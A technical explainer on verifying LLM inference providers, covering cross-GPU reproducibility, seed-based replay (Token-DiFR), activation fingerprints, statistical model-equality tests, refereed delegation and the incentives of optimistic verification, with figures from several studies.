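The same model can give different results on two types of GPU even with the same batch, partly because software libraries choose kernels to suit each chip. Tensor cores, the circuits that do most matrix multiplications on NVIDIA GPUs, also round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Cooper and colleagues gave three models mathematics and science problems on an A100, an L40S and an H100, each from a different NVIDIA generation. Depending on the model and problem set, 31% to 100% of the answers differed between at least two of the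 GPUs.

Their system, ReproFuse, avoids both causes. It uses the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units instead of tensor cores. These units follow the IEEE 754 standard and give the same bits on every GPU generation. The order of addition depends only on the sizes of the matrices. The kernels read 16-bit weights and convert them to 32 bits inside the chip. All three GPUs gave identical bits in direct tests of the linear layers, which multiply values by the model's weights and account for most of the computation.

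ReproFuse doesn't control attention, normalization or sampling, so complete runs could still differ. But the texts were identical in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, and only one problem differed in the twelfth. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention kernel on the H100. An earlier method, LayerCast, also stores weights in 16 bits and computes in 32, but it uses whichever kernel each GPU's library selects, and up to 0.51% of its answers differed.

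ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The comparison with tensor cores matters more to a provider, which would otherwise use them. In tests of individual kernels, ReproFuse typically took 2.4 times as long as the tensor cores' TF32 mode for decode and 5.6 times as long for prefill.

Different GPUs can produce the same text from different logits. The A100 and L40S had exactly the same gap between the top two logits at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched them at only 9.6%. A checker who compared texts would see almost perfect agreement, but comparing hashes of the logits would show a mismatch in practically every answer.

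### What an outside checker needs

Suppose the lender wants to repeat the run that gave the applicant 0.799. The table shows how much can differ between the hosting company's run and the lender's without changing the result.

| Method | Other traffic, same machine | Another machine with the same type of GPU | Different type of GPU | Different software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same result | Same result | No guarantee | No guarantee |
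| LLM-42 | Same result | Same result if the checking pass has the same shape | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| CoRun | Same result | Same result with the same number of slots | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| BlockLock | Same result at a fixed batch size | Same result with the same batch size and widths | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| ReproFuse | Same result in tests | Same result in tests | Identical linear layers, nearly always identical text | Not tested |

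Repeatability on one machine is enough for a provider's engineers debugging a problem. An outsider needs at least the second level, where another machine gives the same result if it has the same type of GPU, the same software and the same number of GPUs sharing the model. Batch-invariant kernels are the most convenient at this level because the lender can run the application alone. With CoRun, the lender would have to fill 255 slots with dummy tokens. With LLM-42, a lender that had the company's text could in principle skip the slow generation and repeat only the prefill and the checking passes.

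Software differences are the hardest to deal with. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites PyTorch's guidance that developers can make training repeatable on a given platform and release, but generally not between a GPU and a CPU. Software can also change the input. Cooper and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed up to 37.6% of the answers, which looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

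If the lender has a different type of GPU, it could rent the right one if the company says which it used. This is a complication with a service like Claude, which runs on chips from three manufacturers. If the lender can't get matching hardware, it needs either kernels that fix the order of every operation on all the hardware involved, as Verde's reproducible operators are designed to do, or a check that tolerates small differences.

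The hosting company must also run its service in a repeatable mode. LLM-42 limits the extra computation this takes by having customers mark the requests that need repeatable answers. But if the lender marked only the applications it planned to check, a dishonest company would know which answers it could safely falsify. The lender would therefore have to mark every application and choose which ones to check only after receiving the answers, which would remove much of LLM-42's saving in computation.

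## Checking by recomputation and by statistical tests

Suppose the lender has a copy of the hosting company's weights but a different type of GPU. If it repeats the run that gave the applicant 0.799, its numbers will differ slightly from the company's, and it has to decide whether rounding or a different model caused the difference. With the weights, the prompt and the sampling seed, it can compare the two runs token by token. If the company also sends some of its intermediate values, a few tokens may be enough. A customer without the weights can only compare output texts, which takes a hundred or more requests and cannot detect some forms of cheating.

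### Replaying a run with the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues introduced Token-DiFR (for "token divergence from reference") in November 2025 for a verifier who has the weights, the prompt and the seed. It relies on the Gumbel-Max trick, in which the provider's software adds noise to each logit and returns the token with the largest sum. To get the noise for token i, the software uses the seed to draw a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

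gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

To see why this gives the right probabilities, let wᵢ = −ln uᵢ, which behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Substituting it gives zᵢ = −T·ln(wᵢ/exp(ℓᵢ/T)), so the largest zᵢ belongs to the token with the shortest waiting time wᵢ/exp(ℓᵢ/T). Dividing by exp(ℓᵢ/T) makes the event happen that many times as often, so its rate is exp(ℓᵢ/T). The probability that a token's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is pᵢ.

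To check an answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the complete answer to its own copy of the model as a single input, which gives it the logits at every position. It then recreates the noise from the seed, computes the sums and finds the token it would have chosen itself. The score for each position is

s = min(z(own token) − z(provider's token), Δ),

where Δ is a cap that stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the result. The score is 0 if the tokens match. Otherwise it is the amount by which the gap between the two logits would have to shift to explain the provider's choice. If the verifier's top-k or top-p limit excludes the provider's token, the score is set by the cap. The verifier always continues from the provider's text, so one changed token doesn't spoil the comparison of the rest.

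Here is an invented example with three tokens at temperature 1:

| Token | Logit | u | Noise | Sum | Score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.405 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.02 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.722 | 1.12 | 2.12 | 0 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.578 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.52 |

The verifier would have chosen B. If the provider returned A, a shift of 0.02 would explain it, which is smaller than the 0.063 that Cooper and colleagues typically saw between two types of GPU. If the provider returned C, the gap would have to shift by 1.52, which is hard to explain by rounding. Without the seed, the verifier would have had little reason to object to C, because an honest run returns it 9% of the time.

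One token rarely provides enough evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch. To choose a threshold, it first generates texts under the agreed specification on hardware it trusts, scores them the same way, and sees how high the averages go. It might then set the threshold so that 1% of honest batches exceed it. An auditor who tested one batch a day with this threshold would flag an honest provider three or four times a year, so a single failure is a reason to test again. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, choosing the cap well sometimes reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

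### What replay can detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens usually matched. But the match rate alone is weak evidence, and much of the information is in the size of the mismatches. Most tokens are nearly certain whatever the sampling noise, so copies of the models with 4-bit weights still matched at 92 to 93% of positions, and unmodified models with the wrong seed matched at 76 to 85%.

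The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that was the hardest of the three to check. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures in brackets are based only on thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The 8-bit cache stores intermediate values for earlier tokens at lower precision.

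| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) | 0.528 (0.50) |
| 300 | 0.9993 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) | 0.556 (0.50) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) | 0.624 (0.50) |
| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.769 (0.50) |

The headline result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, therefore makes the test look slightly better than it is. A verifier that can tolerate only a few false alarms needs closer to 1,000 tokens.

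Short answers are a problem for the lender, since a score like 0.799 is only a few tokens long. With three tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.58. The lender would have to pool several hundred applications, and the result would apply to the whole batch, not to any one applicant. A crude change to a single score, such as replacing 0.9 with 0.7, might still be noticeable because the verifier's top-p limit could exclude the false token. With Llama 3.1 8B, the limit excluded only about one honest token in 2,000 to 2,500, so an excluded token would be suspicious but not conclusive.

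The type of GPU made almost no difference for the two smaller models. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99.9% of tokens matched when provider and verifier had the same setup, but 97% matched when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200. Honest A100 runs averaged a score of 0.02, the same as H200 runs with the 8-bit cache. A verifier that accepts both GPUs has to tolerate averages of this size. With matching setups, the team could detect even the small change in temperature within a few thousand tokens.

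A provider could exploit this tolerance to cheat. The average score for 4-bit weights was 0.05, so a provider with an H200 could generate about 40% of its tokens with the 4-bit copy and still average 0.02. The verifier could also check how often tokens fell outside its sampling limits, which happened about ten times as often with the 4-bit copy as with the honest A100.

If hardware differences aren't an obstacle, the verifier can detect partial substitution by checking more tokens. When the provider uses the 4-bit copy for a share q of its tokens, the average score rises only q times as much as it would under full substitution. Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the verifier needs about 1/q² times as many. If 1,000 tokens are enough to detect full substitution, detecting 10% substitution requires about 100,000, which cost less than a dollar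 at a few dollars per million tokens.

Different software can affect the output more than different hardware. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM, only 95% of tokens matched, and the mismatches were as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main honest baseline for this reason. Whether such a provider counts as honest depends on whether the specification names the software.

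### The cost of replay and the need for a seed

Replaying an answer takes less GPU time than generating it because, as in LLM-42's checking passes, the model can process known tokens in parallel. To generate 500 tokens, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory 500 times. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. A verifier that replays a random 1% of answers from the provider's logs would therefore need 0.2 to 0.3% of the GPU time used to generate them all. But the verifier still needs hardware that can hold the model.

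A verifier without the seed can fall back on cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens in the answer, where p is the probability that its own model gives each token. The original model tends to give a weaker model's choices lower probabilities, which raises the average. Detecting quantization this way takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens as with Token-DiFR, and the provider can defeat the test by lowering the temperature. With Qwen3-8B, 4-bit weights raised the average from 0.38 to 0.40, but lowering the temperature to 0.89 brought it down to 0.37. The same temperature change raised the average Token-DiFR score slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06, because the altered model still chose tokens that didn't fit the noise.

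To use Token-DiFR on ordinary traffic, the customer must be able to set the seed, and the provider must disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. Disclosure is easy for providers that use vLLM unmodified, because its code is public. Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a check for speculative decoding but have not tested it. It would require the provider to record how the software arrived at each token.

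At temperature 0 there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can test a service today. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were between those of the original 16-bit model and the same model with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

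### Fingerprints of intermediate values

A matching token is weak evidence of how it was calculated, because many slightly different sets of logits lead to the same choice. The intermediate values, or activations, are much more informative, but there are too many to send in full. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer alone produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens, so the provider has to send a compressed fingerprint instead.

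*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from each block of 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values least, since small ones often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling out. The provider would normally need 4 bytes for each value's position and 2 for the value itself. Instead, its software finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends only the coefficients and one extra number, which take up 258 bytes in total, or about 8 bytes per token.

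The verifier passes the text through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the block if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas are too far apart where the exponents match. In the worst honest run, only 28 exponents differed, well below the limit.

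In Ong and colleagues' tests of TOPLOC with four models and 2,000 prompts, every honest run passed and every run with a different model failed. The tests also detected three hidden system prompts. Providers that ran a 16-bit model but claimed 32-bit precision always failed. But the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit models was small, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed threshold doesn't reliably detect quantization. A customer might also make an honest provider's valid answers fail by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

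Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses a random matrix P with k rows, which provider and verifier generate from a shared seed. If a is the provider's list of activations for a token and â is the verifier's, the provider sends Pa, and the verifier computes the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so a few numbers can replace thousands. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, two tokens gave an AUC of 0.9997, and four gave 1.000 even with fewer than 1% false alarms.

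Karvonen and colleagues also compared how much data the two kinds of fingerprint need to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999. This time they trained a classifier on TOPLOC's values instead of using its fixed threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B on matching GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with an A100 on one side and an H200 on the other, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. Handling this much data takes few resources compared with generating the text, but the provider has to change its software to produce the fingerprints.

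### Consistent with the model, but not from it

A fingerprint shows that a text and a set of activations belong together, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a small model, or have a person write it, then pass it once through the large model and send a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would then still have to run the correct model and would lose the savings. But by their own figures, processing a finished text takes only a third to a fifth as much computation as generating it. A provider that cheated in this way could save well over half the computation if the small model itself used little.

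A shared seed closes this gap because the small model's text would also have to contain the tokens that the large model would choose with the same noise. Even a 4-bit copy of the same model disagrees at 7 to 8% of positions, and an unrelated small model would presumably disagree far more often. Where the stakes are high, Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both activations to check the calculation and the seed to check the choice of tokens.

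### Comparing texts from an API

Many customers have neither the seed nor the activations. They can still collect answers from the service and from a reference they trust, and test whether both come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two texts a and b, let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If x and x′ are answers from the reference, and y and y′ are answers from the API to the same prompt, then

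MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average over all such pairs. If pairs of reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, pairs of API answers at 24, and mixed pairs at only 17, the result is 20 + 24 − 34 = 10. If both sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to 0. To judge whether 10 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often chance alone gives such a value.

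Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, taking about ten 50-token samples per passage. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Its power to detect a swap to a completely different model was 100%, except for pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

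The 2024 audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints deviated used this test. The endpoints belonged to nine companies, all serving Llama models, and Gao and colleagues counted neither 32-bit nor 16-bit weights as a deviation. Each test cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the texts from its Llama 3 8B endpoint differed from the original model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. That endpoint's texts also varied less than they should have, so a different sampling setting could partly explain the result. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

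*AgentProv* (September 2026) applies the same idea to agents by comparing how often the reference model and the API pick each tool. The MMD then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. If the reference searches the web in 70% of cases and answers directly in 30%, while the API's frequencies are 60% and 40%, the result is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Sending the same prompt ten times looks unusual, so a dishonest provider could recognize the test and switch to the right model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once and using prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers with its own copy of the model. The auditor then scores every answer by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks in the model's list of likely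 next tokens. If the API's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 reference answers, its position is 0.30. With an honest provider, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If they bunch together, the API is serving something else.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. With 100 prompts, the average was 0.64 for a 4-bit Llama, 0.59 for a 4-bit Mistral and 0.39 for a 4-bit Gemma. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 0.05, no higher than the rate of false alarms. Hidden system prompts that removed the model's safety restrictions were easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

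The rank-based test was also less sensitive to formatting. One service failed the MMD test every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it failed 21% of the time.

### One-word answers

Both tests usually require a local copy of the model for reference answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) requires only a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own API, so a customer can use its method on closed models that other companies resell. The method relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often and Llama 3.3 returned 53 most often.

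Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, at a total cost of $34.44. He measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no answers in common). Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from different models were typically 0.46 apart. With the best single threshold on this distance, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of substitutes. A cheaper version with 240 questions had an error rate of about 9.5%.

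These error rates are too high to justify accusing anyone after one test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model. An auditor with an error rate of 7.3% would catch about 46 of them but would also flag about 69 endpoints that serve the right model, so three in five alarms would be false. This calculation also assumes that the wrong models are entirely different from the right one. Bruckner didn't measure how well the method detects a quantized copy, which would be much closer to the original.

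Comparing the same model at different companies was harder, partly because their software differs. In 10 of 34 comparisons, the distance was greater than for the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The other 95% of those pairs also pass that mark, so Bruckner overstates the result by describing such services as further apart than two different models typically are. At the extremes, two companies' versions of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.72 apart, while Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.14 from an open Qwen model, as close as two halves of one model's answers.

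The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, including those behind some of the most capable services, because the hidden reasoning changes the distribution of the final word.

### Mixed traffic and production noise

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested what happens when a provider uses a substitute model for only some answers. When the substitute was an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the MMD test lost nearly all its power once the share of substituted answers fell to 20%. It then flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, its power was below 20% even when the 8-bit copy produced every answer, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported for 8-bit copies.

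Mixing makes substitution much harder to detect. If a share q of the answers comes from another model, the average features of the mixture move only a fraction q of the way toward that model's. The MMD is a squared distance, so it is only q² times as large as under full substitution. At 20% substitution, it falls to 4% of that value, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect it. In Gao and colleagues' setup, this means about 6,000 requests instead of 250.

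More samples don't help if honest services also differ from the reference model. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to several services, none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Token-DiFR avoids part of this problem by following the provider's text, but a test that compares whole texts can't, so with enough samples it will flag any provider whose software rounds differently.

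Other common checks did no better against quantization. Programs trained to recognize a model by its style were right about half the time, about as often as by guessing. Quantization barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name reveals at most the model family, and a provider can change the answer with one line in the system prompt.

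Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which give a much stronger signal than the text. In March 2025, 7 of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues reviewed offered them, though some gave only a single token's value. But these values vary with hardware and software, and a provider can stop offering them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to customers reliably catches a determined provider.

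*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixed traffic with a test of resellers that also estimates what share of the answers came from another model. It evaluates the test on 16 models from 10 families.

### Who can use which method

| Method | What the verifier needs | Cheating it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt and seed | Up to about 40% of tokens from a 4-bit copy, going by average scores, if it must accept different GPUs |
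| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Weights, prompt and the provider's fingerprints | Any share of answers that another model wrote, if the right model then processed them |
| Model equality testing | Repeated answers from the API and a reference | An 8-bit copy in 20% of answers |
| Rank-based test | One answer per prompt and a local copy of the model | An 8-bit copy in every answer, for some models |
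| Single-token method | Short answers from the API and a trusted endpoint | About 7% of complete substitutions; its power against mixed traffic is unknown |

For open models, anyone with suitable hardware can run these checks, although the seed and the fingerprints require the provider's help. For closed models, only the developer and those it gives access to the weights can use the replay-based methods. A developer could use Token-DiFR to look for bugs in its own service, and a regulator with access to the weights could use it on requests chosen at random after the provider had answered them.

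A customer who buys access to a closed model from a reseller can compare its answers with those from the developer's own API, but a customer who buys directly from the developer has no independent reference. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing current answers with a sample collected earlier. This can reveal that the service has changed, but not whether it was running the promised model when the sample was collected.

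## Checking parts of a run and settling disputes

Even a quick replay takes hardware that can hold the whole model. A lender without such hardware can still check part of a run. If two providers disagree about a result, rerunning one well-chosen step shows which of them is wrong. With only one provider, the lender can check random parts of the run, hide test tokens in its prompt, or test each matrix product with little computation.

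### Two providers and a referee

Suppose the lender sends the application to two companies that host the same open model, and one returns 0.799 while the other returns 0.803. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs, lets a referee with little computing power settle the dispute, and the lender can be that referee.

Each company records the state of its computation after every step, hashes each state, and publishes a Merkle root of the hashes. Both companies started from the same weights and input but ended with different outputs, so at some step they must have gone from the same state to different ones. The referee finds this step by bisection. It asks both companies for the hash from the middle of the run. If the hashes match, it searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first. Each round halves the part in dispute, and the Merkle roots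 prevent the companies from changing their recorded hashes during the search.

A run of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps takes 20 rounds. This is about the length of a 4,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model, if each multiplication by a weight matrix counts as a step. If the companies first differ at step 700,000, the search begins and ends like this:

| Round | Part in dispute | Step compared | Do the hashes match? |
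|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | Yes |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | No |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | Yes |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | No |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | 699,999 | Yes |

The companies agree after step 699,999 and disagree after step 700,000. The referee obtains the inputs to step 700,000, checks them against the agreed hash, reruns the step and rules against the company that got it wrong. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for neural networks in which each entry also contains a hash of all the earlier values. Once two traces differ, they can never match again, so the search always ends at the first difference.

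The guarantee holds only if at least one company is honest. If both return the same false score, there is no dispute. If they return different false scores, the referee rejects one and accepts the other.

Honest companies must also compute identical bits at every step. Otherwise the search would end at a harmless rounding difference, and the referee would reject whichever company rounded differently from the referee's own machine.

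### Verde and its reproducible operators

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes Gensyn's system for refereed delegation, which was designed mainly for training but also works for inference. The system first finds the training step or forward pass where two providers diverge, then finds the operator (a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication) where they diverge. The providers send their whole lists of hashes instead of bisecting, because the lists are short enough.

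Each entry in the trace records an operator, the sources of its inputs, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. If two providers' entries list different operators, the referee looks up the right one in the agreed model. If the hashes of an input differ, each provider has to show that its version was in the starting data or came out of an earlier operator, which only an honest provider can do. The referee reruns the operator only if the inputs match but the outputs differ, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

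Verde uses a library called RepOps, short for reproducible operators, to get identical bits on different GPUs. RepOps computes many entries of a matrix product in parallel, but it always adds the terms within each entry one after another, in the same order. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, whose results can otherwise vary between chips.

The fixed order slows inference. Compared with standard software, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, a smaller and older GPU. An 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer on an A100, so two providers running it would use about four times the GPU time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs, which they say take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run itself. But they measured the slowdown against standard software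 that also used 32-bit arithmetic. Most providers use faster, lower-precision formats, so the increase for them would be larger. The version tested supports only 32-bit numbers and models that fit on one GPU.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company uses Verde in Judge, a product that lets outsiders verify a model's judgments. It also describes how a second provider can check an answer without generating it again, by taking the first provider's text and checking all the tokens in a single forward pass, as in Token-DiFR.

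### Accepting results unless someone objects

If disputes are rare, fully checking every answer even once may be wasteful. In the optimistic variant, a provider posts a result with a deposit, and the result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a fixed period. If a challenge succeeds, the provider loses its deposit. The lender would have to treat each score as provisional until the period ended.

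*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can work even when the two runs don't match bit for bit. A challenger reruns the model and objects only if the output differs by more than an agreed tolerance. The provider then divides the run into several parts, the challenger picks the first part whose error is too large, and they repeat this until one operator remains. With 32 parts per round, a million steps would take four rounds, compared with 20 for two parts per round. Each part starts from the inputs that the provider recorded, so rounding differences from earlier parts don't add to its error.

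TAO has two ways of judging the last operator. The first is a worst-case limit on rounding errors, which follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and takes little computation to check. On language models, this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the differences that actually occur between GPUs. When Yao and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with changes designed to stay within it, up to 2.4% of the attacks succeeded. The second way uses tighter limits, based on differences measured between four types of GPU, and no attacks succeeded against them. But TAO applies these limits by committee vote, so most of the committee must be honest.

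TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3% when nobody challenged the result. This figure excludes the work of challengers, who need public weights and about as much computing power as the provider. They would also have to see the loan application, so the lender could not leave checking to strangers.

### Who checks when cheating is rare?

Optimistic verification depends on someone checking results that are nearly always right. Let c be the cost of checking one result, q the share of results that are false, and R the reward for exposing a false one. Checking pays only if qR ≥ c, or

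R ≥ c/q.

If a check costs 1 cent and one result in a million is false, the reward for finding a false result must be at least $10,000 to cover the cost of checking. As the share of false results approaches zero, no fixed reward is large enough. *It Takes Two* (2024) states this as a theorem, known as the verifier's dilemma.

If nobody checks, cheating becomes profitable again. Suppose a provider saves g by returning a false result and loses a deposit D if caught, and someone checks with probability p. Cheating is profitable if (1 − p)g > pD, or p < g/(g + D). With a saving of 1 cent and a deposit of $10, checking one result in a thousand is enough to deter cheating. But it is hard to find someone who will do even this much checking, because they would almost never earn the reward.

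Paying for every check also lets a checker collect the fee without doing the work. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers report only "Success" or "Fail", no system of rewards has a stable outcome in which the provider and the checkers are always honest. If the provider never cheats, a checker does best by reporting "Success" without checking.

Checkers therefore have to report something they can get only by doing the work. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a checker commits to its verdict and to the intermediate values from its own run. The protocol then picks random positions in the text, and the checker has to reveal its values at those positions. A checker that skipped the run has no values to reveal unless it can copy the provider's. Rounding makes the values from honest runs differ slightly, so payments also depend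 on how closely a checker's report matches what an honest majority would report.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% of the resources used for the original inference, while Karvonen and colleagues' figures imply a fifth to a third. The two estimates probably measure different things. Generating one answer on an otherwise idle machine is very inefficient, so replaying the answer saves much more time there than on a busy server that generates many answers at once.

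The lender could avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample itself or paying an auditor it trusts, since it has its own reasons to want correct scores.

### Random paths through the network

The main protocol from Anchuri and colleagues, published in March 2026, needs only one provider. It treats the model as layers of neurons, each with one activation:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ).

Here aᵢ are the activations that feed into neuron j from the previous layer, wᵢⱼ are the weights, and φ is a fixed function. The provider runs the model and commits to all the activations. The verifier, who has only the model commitment, picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider opens that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights between them, and the verifier recomputes the result. The verifier then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check,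 layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated neurons worked less well, because different models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers. A path always includes the later layers, where the differences are larger, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM, a cryptographic proof system, on Llama-2-7B. They timed both on a computer with a consumer GPU but took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

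| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra work | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 0.007 milliseconds per opening | 388.3 seconds |
| Verification | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Proof size | About 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |

The protocol is so fast because it gives up most of the guarantee. It keeps only "other-model soundness", which covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. A provider could instead run the right model and alter one activation in a layer of 4,096. A random path would hit that activation with a probability of 1/4,096. To catch the change 95% of the time, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths, which would recompute about 95% of the layer. Anchuri and colleagues describe full soundness for language models as an open problem.

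Even the weaker guarantee assumes that models with clearly different outputs also have clearly different activations. To test this, Anchuri and colleagues passed two models' activations through the same layer of the correct model and measured the difference between the results. They compared an image classifier for dogs and cats with one for dogs and squirrels, using 3,522 pictures of dogs. Across 176,100 random paths, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. They also compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts, and the average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

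These measurements support the assumption, but they don't measure exactly what the verifier checks. The verifier compares each claimed activation with the value it recomputes from that neuron's claimed inputs. If a substitute model differed from the right one only in its first layer, their activations could differ in every layer, but the verifier's check would fail only in the first. Checking a path would probably still catch the substitution, because a path crosses every layer. The language-model comparison also didn't include a quantized copy, which is a more likely substitute for a provider that wants to cut costs.

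Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces. In one attack on Llama-2-7B, they searched for activations that would produce a chosen output. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations always differed from the real ones by at least 0.373. Another attack, which swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens, reduced the difference to 0.031. The forgeries failed, but a better attack might succeed.

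Each proof also reveals some of the weights, so the protocol suits open models better than secret ones. The verifier has to choose the path live, because a non-interactive version would let the provider retry in private.

### Test tokens in encrypted prompts

Some methods let a provider run a model on an encrypted prompt without seeing the text. These methods are slow, but Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a customer who already uses one can also check that the output came from the given model, with little extra overhead.

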